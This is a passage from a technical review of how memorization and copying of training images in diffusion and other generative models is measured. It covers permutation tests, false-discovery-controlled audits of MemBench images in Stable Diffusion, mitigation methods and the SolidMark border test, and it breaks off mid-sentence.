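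Their alternative looks at each training point $x$ separately. A sample is a copy if it falls in some ball $B$ around $x$ that satisfies

$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(B)\le\gamma$$

where $q(B)$ is the probability that the model outputs a point in the ball and $p(B)$ is the probability that the data source does. With $\lambda=20$, the model must produce points there at least 20 times as often as the source. The share of samples that meet the definition is a memorization ratio with no fixed distance threshold, and the method detected copying at 10%, the lowest rate tried. The difficulty is estimating $p(B)$ for a ball so small that it may contain only one training point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extrapolate from larger balls, which works only if the data source is smooth enough.

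### The relabelling test

Majhi and Bagchi avoid the normal null distribution and build one from the images themselves:

1. Take the model's samples, its training images and an equal number of held-out images.
2. Calculate a score for how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out ones. One option is the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image.
3. Pool the real images and randomly label half of them "training" and half "held-out", leaving the samples unchanged.
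4. Calculate the score again with the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and see how often the new score is at least as high as the original one.

With $B$ relabellings, of which $b$ reach the original score, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If 3 of 199 relabellings reach the original score, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. Adding 1 to both counts includes the true labelling among the possible labellings. Without this, the p-value could be zero, an error that *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

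The test works because a model that has memorized nothing generally produces samples no closer to its training images than to other images from the same source. If it produces one kind of picture more often, its samples will also be close to held-out pictures of that kind. The samples from the narrow normal distribution lie close to all the real points, so randomly relabelling those points as training or held-out gives similar scores. The table shows the results with 1,999 relabellings.

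| Model of the ten-dimensional data | Mean distance to nearest training point | Data-copying score | Relabelling p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct width, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too wide, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct width, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The test is exact, so its error rate stays within the chosen limit for any number of images and relabellings. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this holds for permutation tests in general, with any score chosen before seeing the data. The labels must be exchangeable, meaning that every way of assigning them is equally likely if the model has memorized nothing.

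If researchers randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 pictures for training and hold out the rest, the two sets differ only by chance. If the held-out pictures come from a different website or a later year, the test may reject the null hypothesis because the pictures differ, even if the model copied nothing.

Majhi and Bagchi had no random split for Stable Diffusion, so they had to assume that their two sets of real images were exchangeable. When they generated images from captions of pictures the model had not memorized, the data-copying score still gave p-values below 0.05 after relabelling, which suggests that the two sets were not perfectly matched. Their audit of single images uses a different null distribution.

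### Results for the 29 generators

Majhi and Bagchi tested 16 diffusion models and 13 generators of two older types, variational autoencoders and adversarial networks. They trained each on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 samples from it. They counted a sample as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. This threshold is the same for every training image in a test, unlike the threshold in the one-third rule.

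By this measure, at least a fifth of the samples from each of four diffusion models were copies. Another 24 generators copied almost nothing. Eleven of these were diffusion models, which produced at most six copies each, and the other 13 were older types of generator, which produced none. The remaining diffusion model, trained on 1,000 images for three times as long as the others, produced 24 copies. The researchers considered it marginal and left it out of the comparison.

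Every test was run with each of two sets of held-out images. One set came from CIFAR-10's official test images, and the other came from a random split of the training images, using those the model had not been trained on. Three generators had been trained on all 50,000 training images, so the official test images were used both times for them.

| Score | Null distribution | Copiers detected (of 4) | Others flagged, random split (of 24) | Others flagged, official test images (of 24) |
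|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying score $Z_U$ | Normal | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image | Relabelling | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Data-copying score $Z_U$ | Relabelling | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Clustered score $C_T$ | Relabelling | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topological score, all distances | Relabelling | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Topological score, near-duplicate distances | Relabelling | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Count of samples at near-duplicate distances | Relabelling | 4 | 0 | 0 |

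The normal null distribution fit poorly. Its mean is zero, but under relabelling the average score ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to +14.8 for an adversarial network. In pixel distance, samples from a diffusion model tend to be closer to every real image than real images are to one another, while samples from an adversarial network tend to be farther away.

Relabelling corrects for this, but the share of samples nearest to a training image still flagged seven of the 24 generators. If none of them depended on its particular training images, we would expect 1.2 rejections at a 5% error rate. Seven or more would occur in about one in 8,000 sets of 24 tests if the tests were independent. Most of the seven rejections are therefore probably correct, meaning that the samples depend on the training images, although almost none are copies. The topological score rejected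 one generator, which is about what we would expect by chance.

The near-duplicate count flagged none of the 24, so its results differed from those of the nearest-image share on seven generators, always in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 1.6%.

### Overfitting without copying

A model overfits when it fits its training images better than other images from the same source, and it can do so without producing a copy. One adversarial network in the comparison was trained on 50 images. For 83.6% of its samples, the nearest real image was a training image, and the nearest-image test rejected the null hypothesis (p = 0.011). But none of its 500 samples came within the copying distance, and the topological score at near-duplicate distances was not significant (p = 0.56).

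Samples can be biased towards the training images before the usual signs of overfitting appear. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models on sets of 1,024 celebrity portraits and generated pictures using the same random noise. Models trained on different sets first became more alike and then diverged, much as Favero and colleagues had observed. The divergence began well before the error on held-out images reached its minimum. Near that minimum, some samples had features closely resembling those of their nearest training images, but fewer than 0.1% counted as copies under the one-third rule.

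They call this phase biased generalization. In their explanation, a network first learns coarse structure, which is much the same in any sample of the data, and then finer details, for which it relies more on its particular training images. Learning those details can still reduce the error on new images. Many researchers stop training when the held-out error is lowest, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues warn that this may be too late where privacy matters.

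A rejection by the nearest-image test is therefore evidence that a model favours its training images, but it does not establish copying. To establish copying, the score has to be limited to distances at which samples are nearly identical to training images.

### Ten planted copies among 500 samples

Majhi and Bagchi also measured how many copies each score needs before the test rejects. They took 500 samples from a model that was trained on 5,000 images and had produced no detectable copies, and replaced some with training images with a little noise added. Each planted copy came from a different training image. They repeated every setting five times.

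With ten planted copies, or 2% of the samples, the near-duplicate count and the topological score computed at the same distances rejected the null hypothesis every time. With five copies, each did so in three to all five repetitions, depending on the amount of noise. The nearest-image share and the data-copying score became reliable only at 50 copies.

A rough calculation explains the gap. If a model has memorized nothing, about 250 of 500 samples have a training image as their nearest real image, with chance variation of at least 11 or so. Replacing ten samples with copies raises this number by only about five, less than the chance variation, because about half of the replaced samples were already nearest to a training image. Fifty copies raise it by about 25. At near-duplicate distances, far fewer samples match by chance, so ten extra matches stand out.

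The planted copies were an easy case because they were perfectly aligned with their originals. A rate of 2% is also high for models trained on large datasets. At the rates Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found for two standard CIFAR-10 models, 500 samples would usually contain no copies.

### Ratio and coverage in the 200-image model

For one diffusion model trained on 200 images, 401 of the 500 samples were copies, and they reproduced 128 different training images. The memorization ratio was 401/500, or 80.2%, and the training-set coverage was 128/200, or 64%.

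The copies were spread unevenly across the training images. If each of the 401 had come from a training image chosen at random, they would have reproduced about 173 different images. The model therefore favoured some images over others, or reproduced some too roughly to meet the threshold. The 72 images that did not appear may be rarer in its output, and more samples would probably reveal some of them.

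A second model trained on the same 200 images copied 130 of them in 394 samples. The two models had 109 copied images in common, compared with about 83 expected if each had copied images at random. Which images a model copies therefore depends partly on the images themselves, not only on the randomness of training.

### What the topological score adds

For each test, the researchers reduce every image to five numbers that capture the main differences among the images, so each image becomes a point in five-dimensional space. One way to picture the topological score is to place a ball of the same radius around every sample and every training image. The regions where sample balls overlap training balls form separate pieces. If the radius is small, each copied training image produces one piece, however many samples copied it.

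Kawamura, Majhi and Mitra (2026), in *The Intersection Euler Characteristic Profile*, developed the measure behind the score. The Euler characteristic of a flat shape is its number of pieces minus its number of holes, and the definition extends to more dimensions. If $\chi_T(r)$ is this number for the overlap with the training images at radius $r$, and $\chi_H(r)$ is the number for the held-out images, the recommended score is

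$$T_{\text{small}}=\int_0^{r_0}|\chi_T(r)|\,dr-\int_0^{r_0}|\chi_H(r)|\,dr$$

where $r_0$ is the near-duplicate distance. In effect, it counts distinct copied images at every radius up to the limit and adds up the results, then subtracts the same total for held-out images.

The number of pieces at a given radius equals the number of copied images if two conditions hold. Training images must be more than two radii apart, which fails for near-duplicates. Every sample within two radii of a training image must also be within one radius of it, which fails if there are rough copies. Kawamura and colleagues add that pieces and holes can cancel. A ring-shaped overlap, for example, has one piece and one hole, so it counts as zero.

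In an artificial test, one set of samples copied 100 images once each, and another copied five images 20 times each. The share of samples nearest to a training image was 59.2% for both. The number of extra pieces, compared with held-out images, was 92 for the first set and 10 for the second. For the 200-image model, this number was 116, close to the true 128. It is less useful when copies are rare, ranging from −11 to 10 for models with zero to six copies.

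Counting the distinct training images that have a sample within the threshold measures coverage more directly, and Majhi and Bagchi use this tally to check the piece count. The topological score's main advantage over the near-duplicate count is that its result depends less on the threshold. They varied the threshold between 0.15 and 0.5 of the typical spacing for six generators with borderline results, which changed the near-duplicate count's decision for three of them and the topological score's decision for two. At the strictest setting, the near-duplicate count missed the 500-image model, one of the four copiers, while the topological score detected it at every setting. They do not claim that the topological score is better at avoiding false alarms.

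### A ground truth defined by distance

The labels "copier" and "non-copier" come from a distance threshold, and the near-duplicate count uses nearly the same rule, so its zero false alarms are partly built in. Agreement is still not automatic, because the count uses a five-number version of each image instead of the full pixels. When the count's threshold was raised to half the typical spacing, it flagged one model trained on 1,000 images and another trained on 5,000. Those are false alarms only because the labels still used a quarter of that spacing. If the labels had also used half, some of the samples behind these results might have counted as copies.

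Like other pixel rules, the threshold misses mirrored, shifted and partial copies. A person might recognize a training picture in a distorted sample from the adversarial network trained on 50 images, but a rejection would still be labeled as overfitting without copying. Majhi and Bagchi acknowledge that a score limited to near-duplicates cannot detect looser resemblance.

The researchers also compared each model's samples with at most 2,000 of its training images, so the search covered only 4% of the training set for the diffusion model trained on all 50,000 images.

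The comparison also provides little evidence about intermediate rates of copying. The non-copiers had copy rates of at most 1.2% and the copiers had rates of at least 20%, with only the marginal model, at 4.8%, in between. Excluding doubtful cases, as *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* also does, makes any detector look more accurate than it would be in use.

The argument against the normal null distribution does not depend on these labels, because the narrow model had no access to the training points and could not have copied them. The planted-copy experiment supports limiting a score to near-duplicate distances more strongly than the comparison of 29 generators does, because the researchers knew which samples were copies without measuring any distance.

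## Sixty-one memorized images audited with an error rate

The relabelling test produces one result for a whole model, but the owner of a picture needs to know whether the model copies that picture, so *The Null Is the Hard Part* also audits single images. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 images that other researchers had listed as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fixed similarity threshold flagged 39 of them. A test with a controlled error rate confirmed 36 when it used each image's typical similarity and about 46 when it used the highest. The choice of measure matters much more when evaluating methods meant to reduce copying. Under one such method, the fixed threshold still flagged 21 images, while the test of typical similarity confirmed none.

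### MemBench and its trigger prompts

The 61 images come from *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024), a benchmark for methods that reduce copying. It lists 3,000 prompts that lead Stable Diffusion 1 to reproduce 151 known images. Webster's list has about a ninth as many prompts but almost three quarters as many images.

The team searched for memorized images without using the training data. Their software changed a prompt one word at a time, favouring prompts that influenced the first denoising step unusually strongly, which is a sign of memorization. They then generated 100 samples from each promising prompt and looked for groups of at least 20 similar ones. They searched the web for the same picture and checked the matches by eye, though a match on the web does not prove that the picture was in the training set.

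They also created variations of prompts that already worked. The benchmark has about 20 prompts per image, so its 3,000 prompts amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent cases.

Hong and colleagues generate ten samples per prompt and report, among other scores, the share of samples whose SSCD similarity to a memorized image is above 0.5. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share was 45.1%. Majhi and Bagchi used the same threshold to classify images, marking an image as memorized if at least one sample scored above 0.5. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) uses it to test its own method of preventing copies.

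By the time of the audit, only 61 of the images were still online. These images had 1,826 trigger prompts, and Majhi and Bagchi generated one sample from each prompt, which gave a median of 21 samples per image.

### The false-discovery rate

The rule flags 39 images but gives no estimate of how many are errors. A p-value for each image would help, but a cut-off of 0.05 produces many errors across many tests. If a model had memorized none of the images, this cut-off would still flag about three of 61 on average, or 118 of 2,365.

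Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of errors among the results that a procedure selects. If it selects $R$ images and $V$ of them are not memorized, the false-discovery rate is

$$\text{FDR}=E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the procedure selects nothing. If a model has memorized none of the images, every selection is an error, and the false-discovery rate equals the chance of selecting at least one image.

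To keep the rate at or below a level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $k$-th one a limit of $qk/m$. It finds the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, then selects that image and all those before it. Here is an example with five images and $q=0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
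| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

The procedure selects the second image, even though that image exceeds its limit, because the third image is within its own limit. It excludes the fourth image, which an ordinary cut-off of 0.05 would have included.

Majhi and Bagchi say that the audit certifies the images it selects. The 5% applies to the selected set on average over repeated audits, so it does not mean that a given certified image has a 95% chance of being memorized.

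### Why random images are a poor comparison

The p-values are only as reliable as the null distribution used to compute them. One way to test for copying is to generate a sample from an image's caption and check whether the sample is closer to that image than to random images. If the image ranks among the closest to the sample, the model may have copied it.

Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 2,365 control images, which were training images they assumed were not memorized. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 596 of them, or 25%, at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%.

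The errors arise because a caption describes its own image. If the caption is "red bicycle against a brick wall", a new picture of a red bicycle will usually resemble the original photograph more than it resembles random photographs of kitchens and dogs. The original ranks high even though the similarity is low. For the control images, the median SSCD similarity between a sample and the image whose caption produced it was 0.052, and one of the 2,365 samples exceeded 0.5.

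A fair comparison therefore measures the similarity between each control image and samples generated from its own caption, so that the caption affects both sides of the comparison.

### Why pooled samples make the null too narrow

The audit's main score is the median similarity between an image and its samples, so the null distribution must also consist of medians. Generating many samples for every control takes a lot of computing. It takes less computing to generate one sample for each of many control captions, pool the similarities, and repeatedly take the median of 21 values drawn from the pool.

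This makes the null distribution too narrow, because some captions lead to consistently higher similarities than others. Suppose these differences between captions have variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the differences between samples from one caption have variance $\sigma_s^2$. For an average of $n$ samples, the variances are

$$\text{one caption: }\ \sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{pooled captions: }\ \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

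Pooling samples from different captions reduces the effect of any one caption, which drawing more samples from that caption cannot do. If both standard deviations are 0.05 and $n$ is 21, the standard deviation of the average is 0.051 for one caption and 0.015 for the pool.

Medians behave similarly. Majhi and Bagchi measured a standard deviation of 0.050 for medians from single control captions and 0.016, about a third as much, for medians from the pool. With the narrow null, ordinary scores looked extreme and the procedure selected 47 of the 61 images. Some of the additional images may be real copies, but the 5% error rate no longer holds.

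### Thirty-six certified images

For the final audit, Majhi and Bagchi used 300 control captions with 12 samples each. They calculated p-values as in the relabelling test, with controls in place of relabellings. For example, if seven controls have a median similarity at least as high as an image's, that image's p-value is (7 + 1)/(300 + 1), or 0.027.

The audit certified 36 of the 61 images. To be certified, an image in effect needed a median similarity above 0.179, far below the usual SSCD threshold of 0.5. The lowest median among the certified images was 0.202, and the highest among the other 25 was 0.152. As a group, those 25 scored slightly higher than the controls (p = 0.014), so some may be copied faintly or occasionally.

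The number of control captions limits how small a p-value can be. With 61 controls, the minimum is 1/62, or 0.016, which is above the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for every rank below 20, so the audit could certify either no images or at least 20. It certified 32 with 61 controls and 36 with 300. Extra samples per image helped much less. With only two samples per image, the audit certified about 37 on average, although this may not hold on other benchmarks.

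The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is also conservative when many of the tested images are memorized, because its actual error rate is at most $q$ times the share of tested images that are not memorized. A variant called Storey's procedure estimated that share at 29% and used the unused error allowance to certify more images, 44 in total.

To check for false discoveries, the researchers repeatedly treated 61 of the controls as candidates and compared them with the other 239. The audit selected one or more of them in only 0.01% of 20,000 random splits. The rate is this low partly because having 239 controls limits how small a p-value can be, so the procedure cannot select anything unless at least six candidates score above every control.

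Some of the controls could be memorized images, since they come from the most duplicated part of the training data. That would raise the null distribution and make the audit miss copies, a less serious problem than a null that is too low.

### Typical copies and occasional copies

The fixed rule flagged 39 images and the audit certified 36, with 30 images in both groups. Nine passed only the rule, six passed only the audit, and 16 passed neither.

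The rule uses an image's highest similarity score across the samples, and the audit uses the median. Suppose 2 of 12 samples score 0.8 against an image and the other ten score 0.05. The rule flags the image because the maximum is 0.8, but the audit does not certify it because the median is 0.05. If all 12 samples score 0.25 instead, the audit certifies the image and the rule misses it. The audit therefore detects copying that is typical of the samples, even when it is inexact, while the rule can detect a single strong copy.

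To separate this difference from the effect of the fixed threshold, Majhi and Bagchi also compared the maximum with a null distribution. They used 12 samples for each image and each control, because taking more samples makes a high maximum more likely. This test certified about 46 images on average, while the median certified about 35 from the same number of samples. The images certified by the maximum included all six that only the median had found, about seven of the nine that only the rule had flagged, and three that neither had identified.

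The nine images flagged only by the rule had a median similarity of 0.122, and typically 7% of their samples exceeded 0.5. The model therefore seems to copy most of these images, but only occasionally. False flags were probably rare. If one unrelated sample in 2,365 exceeds 0.5, as among the controls, an image with 21 samples has about a 0.9% chance of being falsely flagged. The rule's larger weakness on this benchmark is that it misses copies with similarity below 0.5.

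Only 39 of the 1,826 samples (2.1%) were close enough in pixel distance to count as near-exact copies, and they reproduced five images. The samples mostly copied layouts. Certification therefore shows only that the samples resemble an image more than chance would explain. This is a weaker finding than the near-exact reproduction that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues required in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

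### Scoring methods that reduce copying

MemBench is mainly meant to compare ways of preventing copies during generation. Two of the four methods insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Another adjusts the prompt's embedding to weaken its influence on the first denoising step. The fourth changes the network's attention to the marker that opens the prompt, which draws attention away from the words that trigger the copy.

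Majhi and Bagchi generated new samples with each method for both the trigger prompts and the control captions. The certified images in the table are those that passed the median test, and the last column covers 1,811 samples.

| Method | Images flagged by the rule | Images certified | Samples above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 | 24.7% |
| Four random words | 22 | 11 | 9.4% |
| Four random numbers | 22 | 10 | 10.0% |
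| Adjusted embedding, MemBench's target | 21 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Adjusted embedding, stronger target | 9 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Changed attention | 17 | 6 | 6.3% |

Adjusting the embedding to MemBench's target removes less than half of the memorized images if judged by the rule, but all of them if judged by the median.

Both results can follow from the same change. Suppose a method reduces the share of copies among an image's samples from 60% to 10%. With 21 samples, the chance of at least one copy is still

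$$1-0.9^{21}\approx89\%$$

so the rule will probably flag the image both before and after. The median falls from the level of a copy to the level of an unrelated sample, so the image loses its certification.

According to the abstract, memorization roughly halved under MemBench's rule. That is true of the number of images with at least one sample above 0.5. But Hong and colleagues report a share of samples, which fell much further, from 45.1% to between 5.9% and 9.4% with similar settings on all 3,000 prompts. Part of the difference between the old and new conclusions therefore comes from counting images instead of samples.

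An image that loses its certification may still be copied, because the loss means only that the median was no longer high enough to stand out from the controls. With the embedding adjusted to MemBench's target, 73 samples across 21 images still scored above 0.5. A user who receives one of those samples gets a likely copy. The calibrated maximum would be a better measure of the copying that remains.

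Median similarity provides separate evidence that typical copying decreased. It fell for all 36 certified images under every method, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the controls changed by less than 0.01. The images that stayed certified after random words or numbers were inserted had originally been copied about as strongly as those that lost certification, with similarities of 0.458 and 0.451.

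A method can also reduce similarity by spoiling the picture or ignoring the prompt. Hong and colleagues therefore used the image-text network CLIP to measure how well each sample matched its prompt. The strongest embedding adjustment they tried left only 0.1% of samples with a similarity above 0.5, but lowered the CLIP score from 0.273 to 0.242. They take a drop this large as a sign that the pictures may be only loosely related to their prompts.

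An image can differ from the memorized one and still fit the prompt. When the team entered the trigger prompts into Google's image search, the results had an average similarity of only 0.088 to the memorized images and a CLIP score of 0.310. A good method should therefore be able to produce such images.

### Hidden images

The four methods leave the trained network unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off. Other methods try to remove a memorized image permanently by disabling the parts of the network that seem to store it.

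*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The altered models mostly or entirely stopped reproducing the memorized images when given the original captions, but reproduced most of them again when given other inputs. The methods had broken the link between the captions and the images without removing the images from the model.

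The researchers found that a much longer search could make a model produce almost any picture, even one it had not memorized. They therefore kept the search short and tested it on images the model had not memorized. The short search almost never produced copies of those images.

Retraining the whole network against such inputs worked better. Afterwards, the same kind of search no longer recovered the images. That is stronger evidence of removal than a test with the original captions, although a different search might still recover them.

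These results limit what any audit of trigger prompts can show about a modified model. A drop in the number of certified images applies only to the audited prompts, and other prompts may still produce the same images.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the wrong original

An audit can also fail by comparing the samples with the wrong image. For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi started from 219 prompts that researchers commonly treat as memorized and that Lian and colleagues also use. They matched the prompts to captions in LAION-2B to find the originals, and found images online for 197 prompts. After merging near-duplicates, they had 164 different images, mostly product photographs of flooring.

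They generated eight samples per prompt and compared each sample with the image matched to its prompt. The audit certified none of the 164 images. Their median similarity was 0.030, lower than the controls' 0.058.

Many of the samples were still copies. Of the 1,576 samples, 1,184 (75%) had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164 images, but only 40 were that similar to their own matched image. The model was producing template copies. One group of 65 images showed the same room with different flooring, and a prompt for one type of flooring could reproduce the room from any of them.

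The researchers then compared each sample with all 164 images, kept the highest similarity, and took the median for each prompt. They scored the control captions the same way. This audit selected 189 of the 197 prompts. It counts prompts that lead to a known template, and many prompts share a template, so the result does not mean that the model copied 189 different images.

The error rate is also less reliable here. Most of the 164 images show flooring, while the control captions describe many subjects. A new picture of a carpeted room may resemble a flooring photograph more than a new picture of a dog does, even if the model copied neither. The same problem caused the 596 false discoveries. Captions for flooring pictures that the model had not memorized would be better controls.

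Similar subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the result here. The typical score was 0.72 for the memorized prompts, while the highest control score was 0.16. Subject matter would have to raise scores a great deal to close that gap.

Majhi and Bagchi also grouped the 164 images into 56 families of similar pictures and tested each family. They selected 27 families, but they call the error rate for this count heuristic because each family has its own score, a case the theory behind the audit does not cover.

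### One benchmark and three related models

The single-image audit has been run on only 61 images, all from MemBench. More than half of that benchmark's 151 images for Stable Diffusion 1 were no longer available, and the missing ones may differ from those that remained online. The audit also needs a list of suspected images and prompts, so it can confirm that a model copies some of those images but cannot estimate how much of the training set the model copies or how often ordinary users receive copies.

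The same audit certified 36 images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 35 for version 1.5 and 30 for RealisticVision 5.1. All three models had 26 of these images in common. The overlap is weak evidence that different models tend to memorize the same pictures, because version 1.5 continues the training of 1.4, and RealisticVision is a fine-tuned version of 1.5. The later models may have inherited the copies.

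The audit also assumes that an image the model has not memorized would score like a control. This match is imperfect because a memorized image's samples came from many trigger prompts, while each control's 12 samples came from a single caption. Limiting the memorized images to 12 samples each hardly changed the result, with about 35 certified on average, but the difference in prompts remained. That difference probably makes the audit more cautious, since a median over several prompts is less likely to be high by chance.

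*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that p-values that share one set of controls depend on one another. If the controls happen to score unusually low, all the p-values will be too small at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the error rate within 5% on average over possible sets of controls, but a particular audit can exceed that limit.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter correction that accounts for the chance of drawing an unlucky set of controls. In its simulations, the corrected p-values kept the false-discovery rate within the limit for at least 90% of control sets, while ordinary p-values did so only with very many controls. The stricter correction would probably certify fewer than 36 images.

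## Marking or removing training images to test what the model stored

A generated picture can resemble a training image without depending on it, and a model can store information about an image without ever reproducing it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the training set. Some add a random mark to each training image and test whether the model recalls it. In the main study of this kind, most of the recall was no better than guessing. Others remove an image and measure what changes. The effect of removing one image shrinks as the training set grows. It can also be tiny for the pictures models copy most, which are those that occur many times in the training set.

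### A random border around every image

Diffusion models fill in the missing parts of an image better if they have memorized it, but a good completion does not prove memorization, because a model can often infer one half of a face from the other. Kriplani and colleagues avoided this problem with SolidMark, a method that uses a mark unrelated to the picture. It surrounds each training image with a border in a single shade of grey, chosen at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). After training, SolidMark gives the model the picture without its border, along with any caption, and the model fills in the border.

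If $k$ is the true grey value and $\hat{k}$ is the average of the border the model produces, the image counts as memorized if

$$|\hat{k}-k|\le\delta$$

The team used tolerances $\delta$ of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005. The picture contains no clue to the grey value, so a model that gets close to that value more often than chance must have stored a link between it and the picture. Researchers had already tested language models similarly by planting random numbers in the training text. Van den Burg and Williams had thought this approach would be hard to transfer to images (*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, 2021).

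Kriplani and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CelebA and on STL-10, a set of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 captioned web images from LAION and trained its denoising network from scratch on 200,000 such images.

### What guessing would score

A guess that ignores the picture has a probability of at most $2\delta$ of falling within $\delta$ of a random grey value. If the guesses are spread evenly from black to white, the probability is $2\delta-\delta^2$, or 19% at the loosest tolerance. Kriplani and colleagues mention that chance matches occur but do not compare their counts with this rate. The table makes this comparison, with the number expected from evenly spread guesses in brackets. For the fine-tuned model, the expected number is calculated assuming one test per image.

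| Model | Images tested | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10,000 | 1,879 (1,900) | 977 (975) | 81 (100) |
| CelebA | 5,000 | 924 (950) | 466 (488) | 37 (50) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 5,000 | 1,085 (950) | 557 (488) | 68 (50) |
| Trained from scratch, images repeated 10 times | 1,000 | 176 (190) | 91 (98) | 9 (10) |
| Trained from scratch, images repeated 100 times | 100 | 30 (19) | 10 (10) | 2 (1) |
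| Trained from scratch, images repeated 1,000 or 2,000 times | 20 | 6 (4) | 4 (2) | 1 (0) |

The STL-10 and CelebA results are what guessing would produce, and only the fine-tuned model clearly did better. The best guessing strategy would average 1,000 matches. The fine-tuned model had 1,085, an excess that luck would produce less than one time in 500. It probably recalled the approximate grey value of 2% to 3% of its training images.

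The last row suggests that the test also misses memorized pictures. Each of those 20 images appeared in training at least 20,000 times, always with the same border. Other models have reproduced images repeated far less often, yet this one came within 0.1 of the right grey value for only six of the 20.

### Duplicates with different borders

In ordinary use, duplicates cause a further problem because each copy gets its own random border. If a picture occurs 100 times with 100 different grey borders, the model could learn the picture perfectly and still have no single correct border to recall. Kriplani and colleagues warn that heavy duplication may cause SolidMark to miss memorization, and recommend using a pixel distance alongside it.

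A test of milder duplication used 50 images, each with two to five copies that all had different borders. The model had ten attempts per image, and a match with any of the borders counted. At the strictest tolerance, the share of images counted as memorized rose from 10% with two copies to 36% with five.

More copies also mean more borders that a guess could match by chance. If the ten guesses were independent, the share expected by chance would rise from 18% to 40%, and if all ten were identical, from 2% to 5%. The real guesses were probably between these cases, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects memorization. With three copies and with five, more images passed at a tolerance of 0.05 than at 0.1, which is impossible if both counts came from the same set of outputs.

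### Methods against copying, tested again

Kriplani and colleagues used a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to retest four methods from Somepalli and colleagues' follow-up study. The methods add noise to the prompt's embedding, insert random words, repeat words from the caption, or insert random numbers. In that study, they lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD similarities by 4% to 16%. In the retest, the change in the number of border matches ranged from −7% to +5%, and Kriplani and colleagues concluded that the methods hardly affect pixel-level memorization.

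However, the test had little room to show an improvement. The published percentages correspond to about 1,067, 549 and 55 matches before mitigation, and guessing alone could account for up to 1,000, 500 and 50 of them. If it did, erasing every stored border would have lowered the counts by only 6% to 9%. Noise also left the count unchanged in a separate STL-10 experiment, but that count was probably at chance level from the start.

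Kriplani and colleagues suggest another reason for the small effect. The test gives the model almost the whole training image, so changing the prompt removes little of the information it can use. Users who type a prompt give the model no such image, so even a much more sensitive border test could miss a real reduction in the copies they receive.

### Their case against pixel distance and SSCD

The team developed SolidMark partly because existing measures had problems. They generated 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked them by the adaptive distance, which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had introduced to exclude plain skies and similar false matches. Most of the ten top-ranked images were still blurry, nearly single-colour pictures that copied nothing, even when the team compared them patch by patch.

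This shows that a low adaptive distance does not prove copying, but any ranking has a top ten, even when the samples contain few copies. At the rates Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found for two standard models, 5,000 samples would contain only one or two copies, so most of the top ten would be false matches under any measure. A better test would count how many false matches pass the usual cut-off.

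Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on images like its training data. They base this advice on difficulties in earlier studies, not on an experiment of their own. For an unusual dataset, they suggest fine-tuning SSCD on it or training a new network, and checking some matches by eye.

### Recognizing a picture and reproducing it

A model that recalls a picture's border can recognize the picture well enough to retrieve something stored with it. The test supplies the picture, so passing it does not show that the model could generate the picture. A few distinctive details might be enough to identify the picture and retrieve the border's grey value. Membership inference is similar in that it can also succeed when a model produces no copies.

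The team cropped, rotated or blurred the picture before the test to find out how much of it matters. At the strictest tolerance, the fine-tuned model's matches fell from 68 to between 42 and 62. They conclude that the model relies on exact pixels rather than the general subject. Guessing would give about 50, so the changes may have removed whatever recall there was, but 68 is not far above 50. At the loosest tolerance, some blurred pictures did about as well as the originals, which suggests that part of the recall does not need exact pixels.

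### Leaving an image out

Van den Burg and Williams measure memorization by training models with and without an image. For a training set $D$ and an image $x_i$ in it, the score is

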